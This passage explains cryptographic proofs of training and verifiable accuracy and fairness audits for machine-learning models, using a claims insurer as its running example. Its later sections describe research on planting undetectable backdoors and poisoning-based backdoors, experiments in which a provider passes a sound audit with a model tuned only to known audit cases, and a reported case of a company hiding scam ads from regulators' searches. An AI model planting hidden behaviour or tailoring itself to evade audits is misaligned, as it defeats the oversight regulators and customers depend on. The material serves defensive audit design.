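The methods described so far don't show how the insurer obtained its model's weights. The insurer could prove that the approved model refused a claim, and attest to every program on the server, even if it had trained that model on medical files it had no right to use. In 2018 Goldwasser asked for proof that a model was trained on the data its maker reported. Cryptographers call this a proof of training and can produce one for small models. For large language models, they can prove single steps of fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a new task) but not a whole training run.

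### What the proof has to cover

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent. The training program runs the model on a small batch of examples (the forward pass), measures the error, and works back through the layers to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error (the backward pass). It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w* = 3, and predicts *w* × *x*. For an example with *x* = 2 and a correct answer of 10, it predicts 6, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 3 − 0.01 × (−16) = 3.16, and the prediction rises to 6.32.

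A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. To prove where the final weights came from, the trainer has to cover:

- the dataset, by committing to every record before training starts;
- the starting weights, which may be random or copied from a public model;
- the random choices, such as the order in which the program uses the records;
- every update, under a stated learning rate and other settings;
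- the final weights, with a commitment to the same model that the regulator audits and the insurer uses.

The proofs must also link up, as NanoZK's layer proofs do. The commitment to the weights after one update must match the commitment to the weights before the next. Otherwise the trainer could switch to different weights between updates.

### Committing first and answering questions later

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, presented ZkAudit, which combines a proof of training with answers to questions that outsiders ask afterwards. The training stage has four steps:

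1. The trainer publishes a commitment to each record, in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training will use the records.
3. The trainer trains the model and makes a zero-knowledge proof for each batch, covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. For any layers it keeps fixed, it proves only the forward pass.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

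Later, somebody can send the trainer a function *F* of the data and the weights. The trainer returns the result with a proof that it ran *F* on the committed data and weights. The trainer can refuse to run *F*, for instance if *F* would print out the training data.

A photographer might want to know whether the trainer used one of her pictures. A neural network can turn any picture into a list of numbers, called features, that are similar for similar pictures. The trainer can prove that the features of every training picture are at least an agreed distance from hers, without revealing anything else about the dataset. The answer depends on the network and distance they agree on, and it covers only the pictures the trainer committed to. If the trainer started from a public model, her picture could have been in that model's training data.

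Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference, because the updates are so small. Take fixed-point numbers with a scale of 100, a learning rate of 0.01 (stored as 1) and a slope of 0.80 (stored as 80). Their product, 80, has to be divided by 100. If the program always rounds down, the result is 0 and the weight never moves. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number instead. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded this way, the trainer shows that

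2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

Here 160 + 100 = 200 × 1 + 60, so *b* is 1 and the weight changes by 0.01. Three image models were 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points more accurate with this kind of rounding than with rounding down.

The researchers tested ZkAudit on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters, and on a small film recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. A classifier for 102 kinds of flower reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.4% in ordinary floating point.

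Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained these models in full but only estimated the cost of proving the whole runs. The lowest estimate for proving a run that came within one percentage point of normal accuracy was $282 at cloud rental prices. The copyright check cost $108 for the flower dataset, or about 10 cents for each of its 1,020 training pictures. Checking whether the recommender had pushed a film down its rankings cost 42 cents with a margin of error of five percentage points and $10.59 with a margin of one.

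The most expensive question to answer was what the recommender would have done with different inputs or settings. The trainer has to train the model twice and prove each training run, which would cost $8,456. The researchers compare this with the $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison makes the method look cheaper than it is, since few such companies rely on a model this small.

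### Why whole runs of large models are out of reach

Each proof has to cover a backward pass as well as a forward pass, and a training run needs a proof for every update. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is often randomised and that each step depends on the state left by the previous step.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, solved part of this problem with a system called Kaizen. The proof for each training step also establishes that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole run. That final proof is about 1.6 megabytes, and an outside party can check it in 130 milliseconds, however long the training lasted.

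The trainer's work still grows with every step. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each batch of 16 images. At that rate, proving one pass through a dataset of 50,000 images would take about 32 days, and training normally needs many passes. *zkDL* (2023), which uses graphics processors, takes less than a second per update for a network of similar size. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that neither system includes softmax, which classifiers normally need in training.

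Newer work has reached much larger models by proving less of the training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a model's original weights fixed. For each large weight matrix, it trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, two matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved one LoRA update on a single example for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At 249 seconds each, 10,000 updates would take 29 days to prove, excluding the commitments.

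*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time needed to prove a training update at about a thousand times that of the update itself. Much of the work comes from intermediate values, all of which the proof has to account for. These total about 2.9 terabytes for one update of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the prover can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory only because it handles one layer at a time.

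Xia and colleagues report that a faster system, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), takes 17 to 31 seconds per update on two to four such processors, but they could not find the size of the model. The system can also enforce rules about the data, such as a limit on how much comes from one source. The proof fails if the trainer swaps in a forbidden record, skips an update or exceeds a limit.

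*ZKBoost* (2026) presents a proof of training for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds a model out of many small decision trees. An insurer may be able to use such a model for its claims instead of a neural network.

### Checking a sample of the updates

The trainer can save most of this work by recording every update and proving or repeating only a few. Liu and Sharma (2026) tried this in *Training Witnesses* on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software stores a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with hashes of the data. It then repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and checks the results. This made training the 2-billion-parameter model take at most 19% longer.

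The fingerprint has to be quick to calculate but hard to evade. The software multiplies each table of weights by a few fixed directions and hashes the result. Suppose the weights are (3, 5) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The product is 1.8 + 4.0 = 5.8. Changing only one weight always changes this number, so a trainer who wants to keep it has to change both, for example to (7, 2). In a real model, the trainer would have to change many weights at once to keep the fingerprint, which is easier to detect when the software repeats an update.

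A verifier who has the weights and the training data can check that one text was used in training and that another was not. Earlier statistical tests could not reliably detect undeclared data.

Repeating a random sample of training updates takes much less computation than a full proof. Repeating 1% of updates gives a 99% chance of catching at least one false update if there are 459, but only about a 10% chance if there are ten. The method therefore works well against a trainer who used a large undeclared dataset, but less well against one who needs only a few false updates.

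The other weakness is that the record-keeping program runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer can't extract, imitate or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for their intended use, researchers competing on a leaderboard, but an insurer with money at stake could pay someone to reverse-engineer the program.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, designed a stronger version for the largest models. Before training, the developer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while devices on the network cables separately hashed the traffic between machines. Without those devices, the developer could invent a consistent set of results for a run that never happened. An auditor would then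 pick steps at random, and the developer would prove in zero knowledge that it had computed them correctly, using the same floating-point arithmetic as in training.

They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Nobody has built it. They list thirteen open problems and think a working version would take about three years. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. That overlooks Kaizen and zkLoRA, which use whole-number arithmetic, but a floating-point version does appear to be missing.

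### Proving the result instead

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, avoids the training history altogether. The trainer proves how well the finished model does on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer proves the committed model's score on those texts.

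This order keeps the trainer from adapting the model to the test. The usual measure is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. If it gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its total loss on them is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 ≈ 2.08. In earlier research, further training on biomedical text lowered a model's average loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, so such a test can show whether fine-tuning worked. The auditor could also compare the losses for two groups of people, or test whether the model has memorised a particular text.

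The proof covers only a forward pass, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For a text of 512 tokens, reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models and roughly half an hour for the largest, but the trainer does this only once per model.

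These figures are sums of separate measurements for the main operations, made on artificial numbers, and some are interpolated. The researchers did not time a complete proof for a real model. A useful test would also need many texts, and if each took as long as the first, 1,000 would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and a day and a half for the largest.

Without the training history, an outside party can't tell which data the trainer used. A claims model trained on stolen medical files could pass any accuracy test, and the stolen files would probably improve its score. Test scores also can't show whether the trainer followed a privacy procedure. With differential privacy, for example, the trainer limits how much any one person's record can affect the model by capping each record's influence on an update and adding random noise. Two models could have identical weights even if only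 one trainer added the noise, so the evidence has to come from the training run. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves the trainer carried out these steps, for models with up to 11.2 million parameters, taking 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record.

Testing a model also gives weak evidence about how it handles rare inputs. A thousand ordinary claims would probably not include the one unusual combination of details that makes the model behave differently.

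### Randomness the trainer cannot choose

Closer inspection of the model might not solve this last problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a trainer can give certain models hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. They therefore looked for ways to prevent the behaviour or make it harmless without detecting it.

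The most direct way is to verify the training. But for some models, the trainer can hide the behaviour even while following the agreed procedure on the agreed data, as long as it controls the random numbers. A proof that covered every update and let the trainer pick its own random numbers would still be valid. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to remove that choice:

- The verifier supplies the random numbers.
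- The trainer proves that it drew them properly.
- Several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

The third way uses commitments. Suppose the insurer, the regulator and a consumer group each choose a number from 0 to 99 and publish a commitment to it. They then reveal 71, 38 and 64. The sum is 173, and dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 73, which becomes the seed for the random number generator. If at least one of them chose at random, the others could not steer the result, because they had to commit before they saw that number. The group also needs a rule for anyone who refuses to reveal their number after seeing the others. Otherwise the insurer could back out whenever it disliked the result.

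The insurer also has to commit to its data and settings before it learns the seed, so that it can't tailor them to the seed. It could still train with one official seed after another and keep the model it liked best, so the regulator would need to register every run, including those the insurer abandoned.

For the same reason, ZkAudit uses public random numbers to order its records. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that a trainer could instead compute the order by hashing the Merkle root of its data. This removes the need for a public source of randomness, but the trainer could keep changing the root until it got an order it wanted.

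A trainer that controls the order of the training data can also more easily lie about which records it used. It may be able to find a second batch that would have produced nearly the same update and claim to have used that one instead. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a trainer has removed someone's data from a model, uses public randomness to limit which batches the trainer can choose. With 10,000 records in batches of 100, the trainer has only 100 batches to choose from in each pass, instead of every possible combination of 100 records.

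For simpler models, the seed need not matter. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a trainer who picks the seed can bias a model even while proving every step. Their method instead proves that the final model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This works for convex problems, where the error is bowl-shaped, so all successful training ends near the same place. If the error is (*w* − 4)², for instance, the distance to the lowest point is half the slope, so the slope of 0.2 at *w* = 4.1 gives a distance of 0.1. Neural networks generally have no single lowest point, so their trainers still need a seed that they did not choose.

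### When the trainer also supplies the expertise

Verified randomness works best when the trainer only rents out computing power. For example, a hospital might specify the data, the type of network and every setting, and pay a company to run the training. The hospital can demand a proof that the company followed those instructions and used the hospital's random seed.

Most customers of such a company want its expertise as well, so the company decides how to clean the data, which network to use, what to reward and when to stop training. A proof shows that the company followed the procedure it chose, but that procedure could itself produce hidden behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it open. The insurer is in the same position, because it both designs the training and carries it out.

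*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that in most current systems, an outside party has to know the training procedure to check the proof. This would let a regulator review the procedure, but developers may dislike it because they often regard their procedure as a trade secret. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the procedure stays secret and the auditor sees only its hash. That would make developers more willing to take part, but it would also keep the regulator from seeing the choices that most need review.

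The starting weights are a similar problem. ZkAudit can begin from a public pre-trained model, and LoRA always begins from an existing one. In both cases, the proof covers only the later training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some hidden behaviour survives further gradient descent, so honest fine-tuning might not remove behaviour planted in the original model. The insurer would therefore need either a proof for the original model, which nobody can yet produce at that size, or a reason to trust whoever made it.

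Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that needs no proof of training. The user adds random noise to each input before giving it to the model, to disrupt the small changes that trigger the hidden behaviour. But the user has to know how large those changes can be, and a trainer who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

### False and missing records

With the recipe and the random numbers fixed, a dishonest trainer can still tamper with the data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that this gives the trainer less power to hide behaviour in the model. If the hidden behaviour comes only from false labels (the answers attached to the training examples), the secret rule must be learnable, because the model learned it from those examples. Somebody with the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can therefore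 reconstruct the rule. This gives a regulator a reason to demand access to the committed data, which would include the false records, though nobody would have marked them as false.

Training data can contain errors and omissions without any secret rule. Before committing to the dataset, the insurer could leave out claims it had paid in certain neighbourhoods or record justified claims as fraudulent. The proof of training would still correctly show that the model came from this dataset. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. They suggest combining it with databases whose answers can be verified and with proofs that the trainer prepared the data correctly. These would connect the training set to the insurer's own database, but that database could also be wrong.

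Better evidence would have to come from people outside the company. A hospital could sign each medical report when issuing it, so that the insurer couldn't alter it later. Customers could receive a signed receipt for every claim and its outcome, and use the published Merkle root to check that the training data included their claim and recorded it correctly. Text copied from the web would be much harder to check, because the people who wrote it have no receipts.

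## Certifying accuracy and fairness without seeing the model

A claims model with a perfect training record can still refuse valid claims, so a regulator may prefer to test the finished model. In Luck and colleagues' scheme, the regulator certifies a committed model if it passes the regulator's test. The certificate's value depends on what the test measures and whether the insurer could prepare for it.

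### Writing the test as a formula

The regulator first turns the test into a predicate, a function that gives 1 if a model passes and 0 if it fails. To test accuracy, it takes an audit set *S* of *n* cases, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*. The error of model *h* on that set is

*ê* = (number of cases in *S* where *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) / *n*,

and the predicate is 1 if *ê* ≤ *t*, where *t* is the agreed limit. A predicate can also combine conditions, such as a limit on errors and correct training on committed data.

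*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early design that works for many kinds of model, from random forests to small language models. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that a reader can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The provider runs the model on every test case and makes a proof of inference for each one. All the proofs contain the same hash of the weights, so a reader can confirm that one model produced all the answers. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the full set of proofs takes up less than 100 megabytes.

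The provider can publish all these proofs together with the model's answers. Anyone can then use them to calculate other measures and check, for instance, whether a face recognition system with good overall accuracy does much better on white men than on everyone else. But a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The provider can instead make one more proof that reveals only the final score, which protects the model better but hides any such differences.

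South and colleagues also suggest an approach they call "predict, then prove", so that customers don't have to wait for a proof. The provider answers immediately and proves the answer later, or only if somebody challenges it. Each challenge covers only one answer, but random challenges also give some evidence about the rest.

### Fairness between groups

Researchers have many definitions of fairness, and a regulator has to choose one before anybody can prove it. Definitions of group fairness compare how a model treats two groups, *a* and *b*, such as men and women. Let *Ŷ* = 1 mean that the model approves a claim. Demographic parity limits the difference in approval rates:

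|P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *a*) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *b*)| ≤ θ.

If the model approves 80% of men's claims and 74% of women's, the gap is 6 percentage points, so the model fails a test with θ set at 5 points. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among valid claims only. Equalized odds compares them separately among valid claims and among invalid ones.

A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose 80% of men's claims and 70% of women's claims are valid. A model that never makes a mistake has an approval gap of 10 points, so it fails the demographic parity test. It passes the other two because it approves every valid claim and refuses every invalid one.

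Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a scheme that checks group fairness on the decisions customers actually receive. It has three phases:

1. The insurer commits to its model and to a set of test records. It chooses a cut-off score for each group that brings the gap below θ, and proves that the gap on those records is small enough.
2. When a customer submits a claim, she and the insurer each sign what they send. She then hashes the claim and the decision together and sends the hash to the auditor, who learns nothing about her from it.
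3. Later, the insurer commits to all the claims and decisions and proves that the gap across all of them is below θ. The auditor draws a random sample from each group. For every sampled decision, the insurer proves that the certified model made it and that the record matches the customer's hash.

The hashes come from customers, so the insurer cannot secretly leave decisions off the list, as it could in an ordinary sample check. The signatures help settle who is at fault if a record doesn't match. The scheme assumes that the insurer, the auditor and the customers don't collude, that customers describe themselves truthfully, and that nobody invents customers. It also uses the customer's group to make the decision, which anti-discrimination law may not allow.

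The auditor samples each group separately because a few false records can change a small group's approval rate a lot. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 customers belong to a minority and the insurer falsifies the decisions for ten of them. This changes the minority's approval rate by up to 10 points, but 200 random checks across all customers would have only an 18% chance of finding a false record. If the auditor instead drew 100 customers from each group, it would check the whole minority.

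To change the measured gap by ε, the insurer has to falsify at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. If the auditor checks ν decisions from each group, it therefore catches the insurer with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 3,800 checks in each group, the insurer's chance of hiding one percentage point of the gap is about one in 190 million. Its chance of hiding a quarter of a point is just under 1%.

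Each customer got an answer in about a quarter of a second because she did not have to wait for a proof. On a laptop, the audit with 7,600 checks took about 83 minutes for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted facts about the applicant. For an image network with 42.5 million parameters serving a million customers, Franzese and colleagues estimate a total of 115 days of computing, compared with 17 years to prove every answer.

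Another approach, used by *FairZK* (2025), is to calculate an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, without running any test cases. *FairZK* took 343 seconds to make a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. This takes much less computation than running test cases, but the limit may be well above the actual gap. The result also depends on whether the summary describes the people the insurer serves.

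### Fairness to one customer

A model can treat men and women equally on average and still refuse a particular woman because of her sex. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each customer a separate fairness certificate.

They use a definition called local individual fairness. Let *x** be the customer's details and *d* a measure of distance that ignores sensitive facts such as sex. The model is ε-fair to her if

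*d*(*x*, *x**) ≤ ε implies *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x**), for every *x*.

In other words, anyone whose other details are within ε of hers gets the same decision, whatever their sex. A larger ε is a stronger guarantee.

Suppose that a model scores a claim as 3*u* + 4*v*, where *u* and *v* are two facts about the claim, and refuses claims that score above 20 for men or above 15 for women. A woman with *u* = 1 and *v* = 2 scores 11, so the model approves her claim. Her point is (15 − 11)/5 = 0.8 from the line where the score is 15, where 5 is the square root of 3² + 4². If she were a man, the distance to the boundary would be (20 − 11)/5 = 1.8. Her certificate is the smaller distance, 0.8.

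The calculation also has to check whether the decision is the same for both sexes. At a score of 17, the model refuses a woman and approves a man, so the certificate should be zero, even though the distances to the two boundaries are 0.4 and 0.6. The main algorithm in Yadav and colleagues' paper, as printed, takes the smallest distance and does not list this comparison as a step. An auditor should check that any working version includes it.

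A neural network with ReLU functions has a more complicated boundary because it divides the possible inputs into many regions and behaves like the simple scoring rule above within each one. The insurer searches outwards from the customer's region until it reaches the nearest piece of boundary where the decision changes, then proves that it searched correctly. To keep the proof small, the insurer measures the distance to the whole flat surface containing that piece. This is never more than the true distance, so the certificate may understate how fairly the model treated her.

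On a set of German loan records, a certificate took 1.17 minutes to make and was 43.5 kilobytes in size, on average, and the customer could check it in seconds. But the networks were tiny, with at most ten units in their hidden layers, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Each proof also reveals how many pieces of boundary the search visited. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models, and suggest certifying only the final layers.

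### When the provider knows the test

Luck and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a provider can pass a cryptographically sound accuracy audit with a very inaccurate model. In one experiment, the certified model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on new data from the same source.

The provider knew the audit cases before it committed, and chose its training data so that an honest training run would produce a model that did well on those cases and badly elsewhere. A proof of training would not have helped, because the provider followed the agreed procedure exactly, without forging a proof or swapping the model.

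The same approach worked against fairness tests, with an approval gap close to zero on the audit set and close to 100 points on other data. In an experiment modelled on the insurer, the refusal rate stayed near an honest model's on the audit cases but approached 100% on new ones. The attacks worked even when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not detect the attacks.

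Most of the experiments used decision trees, which can easily fit individual cases. The effect was weaker for a neural network trained on employment records, which averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on new data. A regulator who believed the audit figure would still be off by 19 percentage points.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. In three of them, the proof relies on data that the provider chooses. In the other three, it is unclear when the provider sees the test, but the suggested data are public datasets, which the provider could study beforehand. FairProof avoids the problem because each customer's own claim is the test. Franzese and colleagues' scheme is vulnerable in its first phase if the insurer supplies the test records, but the later audit of real decisions makes up for this.

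The design by South and colleagues was not among the nine, but it has the same weakness because it proves scores on public inputs, which a provider can prepare for. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) had already distinguished a test that only the tester knows from one that the model's creator knows in advance.

### Commit first, then draw the cases

A regulator wants to know the model's true error *e*, the probability that it is wrong on a new case from the population it will serve. Luck and colleagues therefore define security in terms of the population. A model that has the required property should pass with high probability, and one that clearly lacks it should fail with high probability even if the provider cheats. The usual requirements of binding and zero knowledge also apply.

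Their repair changes the order of the steps:

1. The insurer commits to its model.
2. The regulator draws a fresh sample, which must be independent of both the model and its training data.
3. The insurer proves that the committed model passes on that sample.

Some earlier designs used this order, including one that Daniel Kang and colleagues published in 2022. In that design, the tester also commits to the test set before revealing it, and both sides put down a deposit. A provider that can't prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit. The loss test in *zkLLMPoT* also starts with the provider's commitment.

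With the model fixed before the draw, the regulator can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples. It limits the chance that the error on the sample, *ê*, differs from the true error by δ or more:

P(|*ê* − *e*| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*δ²),

where the e on the right is the constant 2.718. For a margin of 2 percentage points at 99% confidence, δ is 0.02 and the right side must be at most 0.01:

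*n* ≥ ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.02²) = 5.2983 / 0.0008 ≈ 6,622.9.

The regulator therefore needs 6,623 fresh cases, whatever the size of the model or the number of customers. If the insurer had seen the cases first, the model could depend on them, and the inequality would give no such assurance.

A fairness test needs more cases than an accuracy test because each group's approval rate has its own sampling error, and the two errors can add up. The table gives the number of cases needed at 99% confidence, using Luck and colleagues' bounds.

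| Margin of error | Cases to measure accuracy | Cases from each group to measure the approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 265 | 1,199 |
| 5 points | 1,060 | 4,794 |
| 2 points | 6,623 | 29,958 |
| 1 point | 26,492 | 119,830 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. These figures are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate. If the regulator already knew the error rate was around 5%, about 800 cases would give a margin of 2 points.

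The regulator also has to set the pass mark. Suppose it wants to approve models with a true error of up to 5%, and tests them on 6,623 cases. If it set the pass mark at 5% on the sample, many honest models close to the limit would fail by chance. Luck and colleagues add the margin of two percentage points, so a model passes with an error of up to 7% on the sample. A model with a true error of 5% then passes at least 99% of the time, and a model with a true error above 9% fails at least 99% of the time. Between 5% and 9%, the result depends partly on chance.

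So this certificate shows with high confidence that the model is at least 91% accurate, although the regulator was aiming for 95%. To establish 95%, the regulator would have to set the pass mark at 3% error, and an insurer could be confident of passing only if its model's true error were 1% or less. The 1,000 cases in the earlier insurance example give a margin of about 5 points, so a model that made 50 mistakes could have a true error of about 10%.

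Forging a proof is practically impossible, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from which test cases are drawn. An insurer could exploit that risk by submitting models repeatedly. If a bad model had a 1% chance of passing each audit, an insurer that submitted 100 versions, each tested on a new sample, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The regulator should count the attempts and make each test stricter. Allowing for 100 attempts takes 12,380 cases per audit, less than twice as many as before.

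The regulator also cannot reuse the same cases for the next model, because the insurer can train on them once it has seen them. The regulator has to either collect new cases for every audit or use additional cryptography to hide the test from the insurer while it runs.

The repair does not work for certificates of differentially private training. These certificates are about the training data, which the provider has to choose itself, so the regulator can't replace it with a fresh sample. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate key. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of forged data.

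### Finding fresh cases with correct answers

An insurance regulator will find it hard to get cases that the insurer hasn't seen, because the insurer holds the claims. Drawing 6,623 past claims after the commitment is not enough if the insurer trained its model on all of them. Claims that arrive after the commitment are a better source, because the insurer cannot have trained on them and they come from its current customers.

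Someone then has to decide which of those claims the insurer should pay. The insurer's past decisions can't serve as the correct answers, because a model that repeated the mistakes in them would get a perfect score. An independent assessor who spent 15 minutes on each of 6,623 claims would need about 1,656 hours, close to a year's work. That would probably cost far more than the same number of proofs, which would cost about $424 with Solberg's system.

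Assessors also make mistakes, which a larger sample would not correct. If they were wrong about 3% of the claims, the measured error could be off by up to 3 points, which is more than the sampling margin.

Demographic parity is easier to measure because it compares only approval rates, so nobody has to decide which claims are valid. But the auditor needs to know each person's group, which many companies don't record. A small group also requires a larger random sample. If the smaller group made up 5% of customers, the regulator would have to draw about 600,000 people at random to get 29,958 from that group. It would do better to sample the two groups separately.

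Even a good sample goes out of date as the population changes. Suppose an insurer's model has a certified error of 5%, and the next year 10% of claims come from a new kind of storm damage that the model always gets wrong. If its error on the other claims stays at 5%, its overall error rises to 14.5%. The commitment would still match and every proof of inference would still be valid. A regulator should repeat the audit when the mix of claims changes noticeably, as well as whenever the insurer changes its model.

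When customers or models change quickly, occasional audits may always be too late. Continuous checks on real decisions, like those of Franzese and colleagues, show how the insurer treated its actual customers. But as Luck and colleagues point out, these checks cover only decisions the insurer has already made. They also can't easily measure accuracy, because the correct answers arrive late or never. For example, a customer who doesn't appeal may never learn that the insurer should have paid her.

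A regulator could reasonably combine the two by using a fresh sample of assessed claims before approval and checking approval rates continuously afterwards. FairProof certificates would let customers check their own cases, but only if the insurer used a very small model.

### Checking whether a better model was possible

If a fresh sample shows that a model is wrong about 15% of claims, the regulator still doesn't know whether any other model could do better. A buyer has the same problem. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller offering a model with 80% accuracy, supposedly trained on plenty of good data. The buyer can test the 80% figure on a fresh sample, but 80% may be excellent for a difficult task and poor for an easy one.

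In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked whether the seller could prove to a buyer with much less data that its model is nearly the best of its kind. They pointed out that a proof of training would not show this, because even a perfect training run on good data can produce a poor model.

Let *L*(*h*) be the true error of model *h*, and *L*(*H*) the lowest error that any model in a class *H* can achieve. The buyer should accept *h* only if

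*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*H*) + ε.

If the buyer knows that some model in the class makes no mistakes, *L*(*H*) is zero and a small fresh sample is enough. Its size depends on ε but not on how complicated the class is, whereas learning a model from scratch takes more data for more complicated classes. Researchers measure a class's complexity by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way.

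Usually nobody knows the value of *L*(*H*), and estimating it alone could take about as much data as learning. The seller can help by pointing out evidence that every model in the class must make mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with the simplest class, rules with a single cut-off. Suppose that an insurer refuses all claims of $2,500 or more and is wrong 15% of the time. It makes two statements to the regulator:

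- 7% of all claims are below $2,000 and should be refused.
- 7% of all claims are above $3,000 and should be paid.

Any rule with a cut-off of $2,000 or more pays all the claims in the first group, and any rule with a lower cut-off refuses all the claims in the second. If the insurer's statements are true, every cut-off is therefore wrong at least 7% of the time, so the insurer's error is at most slightly more than twice the lowest possible. The regulator only has to estimate the two groups' shares of claims and the error of the insurer's rule from a fresh sample. It does not have to trust the insurer, because false statements would not match the sample.

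For a more complicated class built from many cut-offs, this kind of help reduces the amount of data needed roughly from *d* to its square root. If *d* is 10,000, the amount falls from 10,000 to 100, before accounting for factors that depend on the accuracy required. Mutreja (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that the number of random samples a verifier needs always grows at least as fast as the square root of *d*. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which checking takes nearly as much data as learning, so a prover cannot always help.

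The verifier can sometimes use data that is easier to collect, instead of using less data. In another of their protocols, the prover learns by asking for the correct answer to any input it chooses, while the verifier needs only random examples. For instance, an insurer might pay experts to assess thousands of invented claims, and a regulator could check the resulting model using ordinary claims. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for such protocols and applies them to further classes of yes-or-no functions.

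These classes are much simpler than a modern neural network, and the regulator needs to know which class the insurer's model belongs to before it can ask for the best model in that class. In the basic version, the insurer also sends its model to the regulator. To keep the model secret, the insurer would have to commit to it and answer the regulator's checks with zero-knowledge proofs.

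## Auditing a service without revealing the test questions

Many regulators can only send queries to a service and study the answers, because they cannot yet demand commitments or proofs. An operator that recognises the queries can give the regulator better answers than it gives everyone else. Reuters reported such a case at the end of December 2025. The story appeared in Carrier Management (2025) and, a week later, as Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

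Meta runs a public Ad Library where anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to see how well it dealt with scams. It feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. According to the documents, the aim was to make scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not introduce the rule, and Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries.

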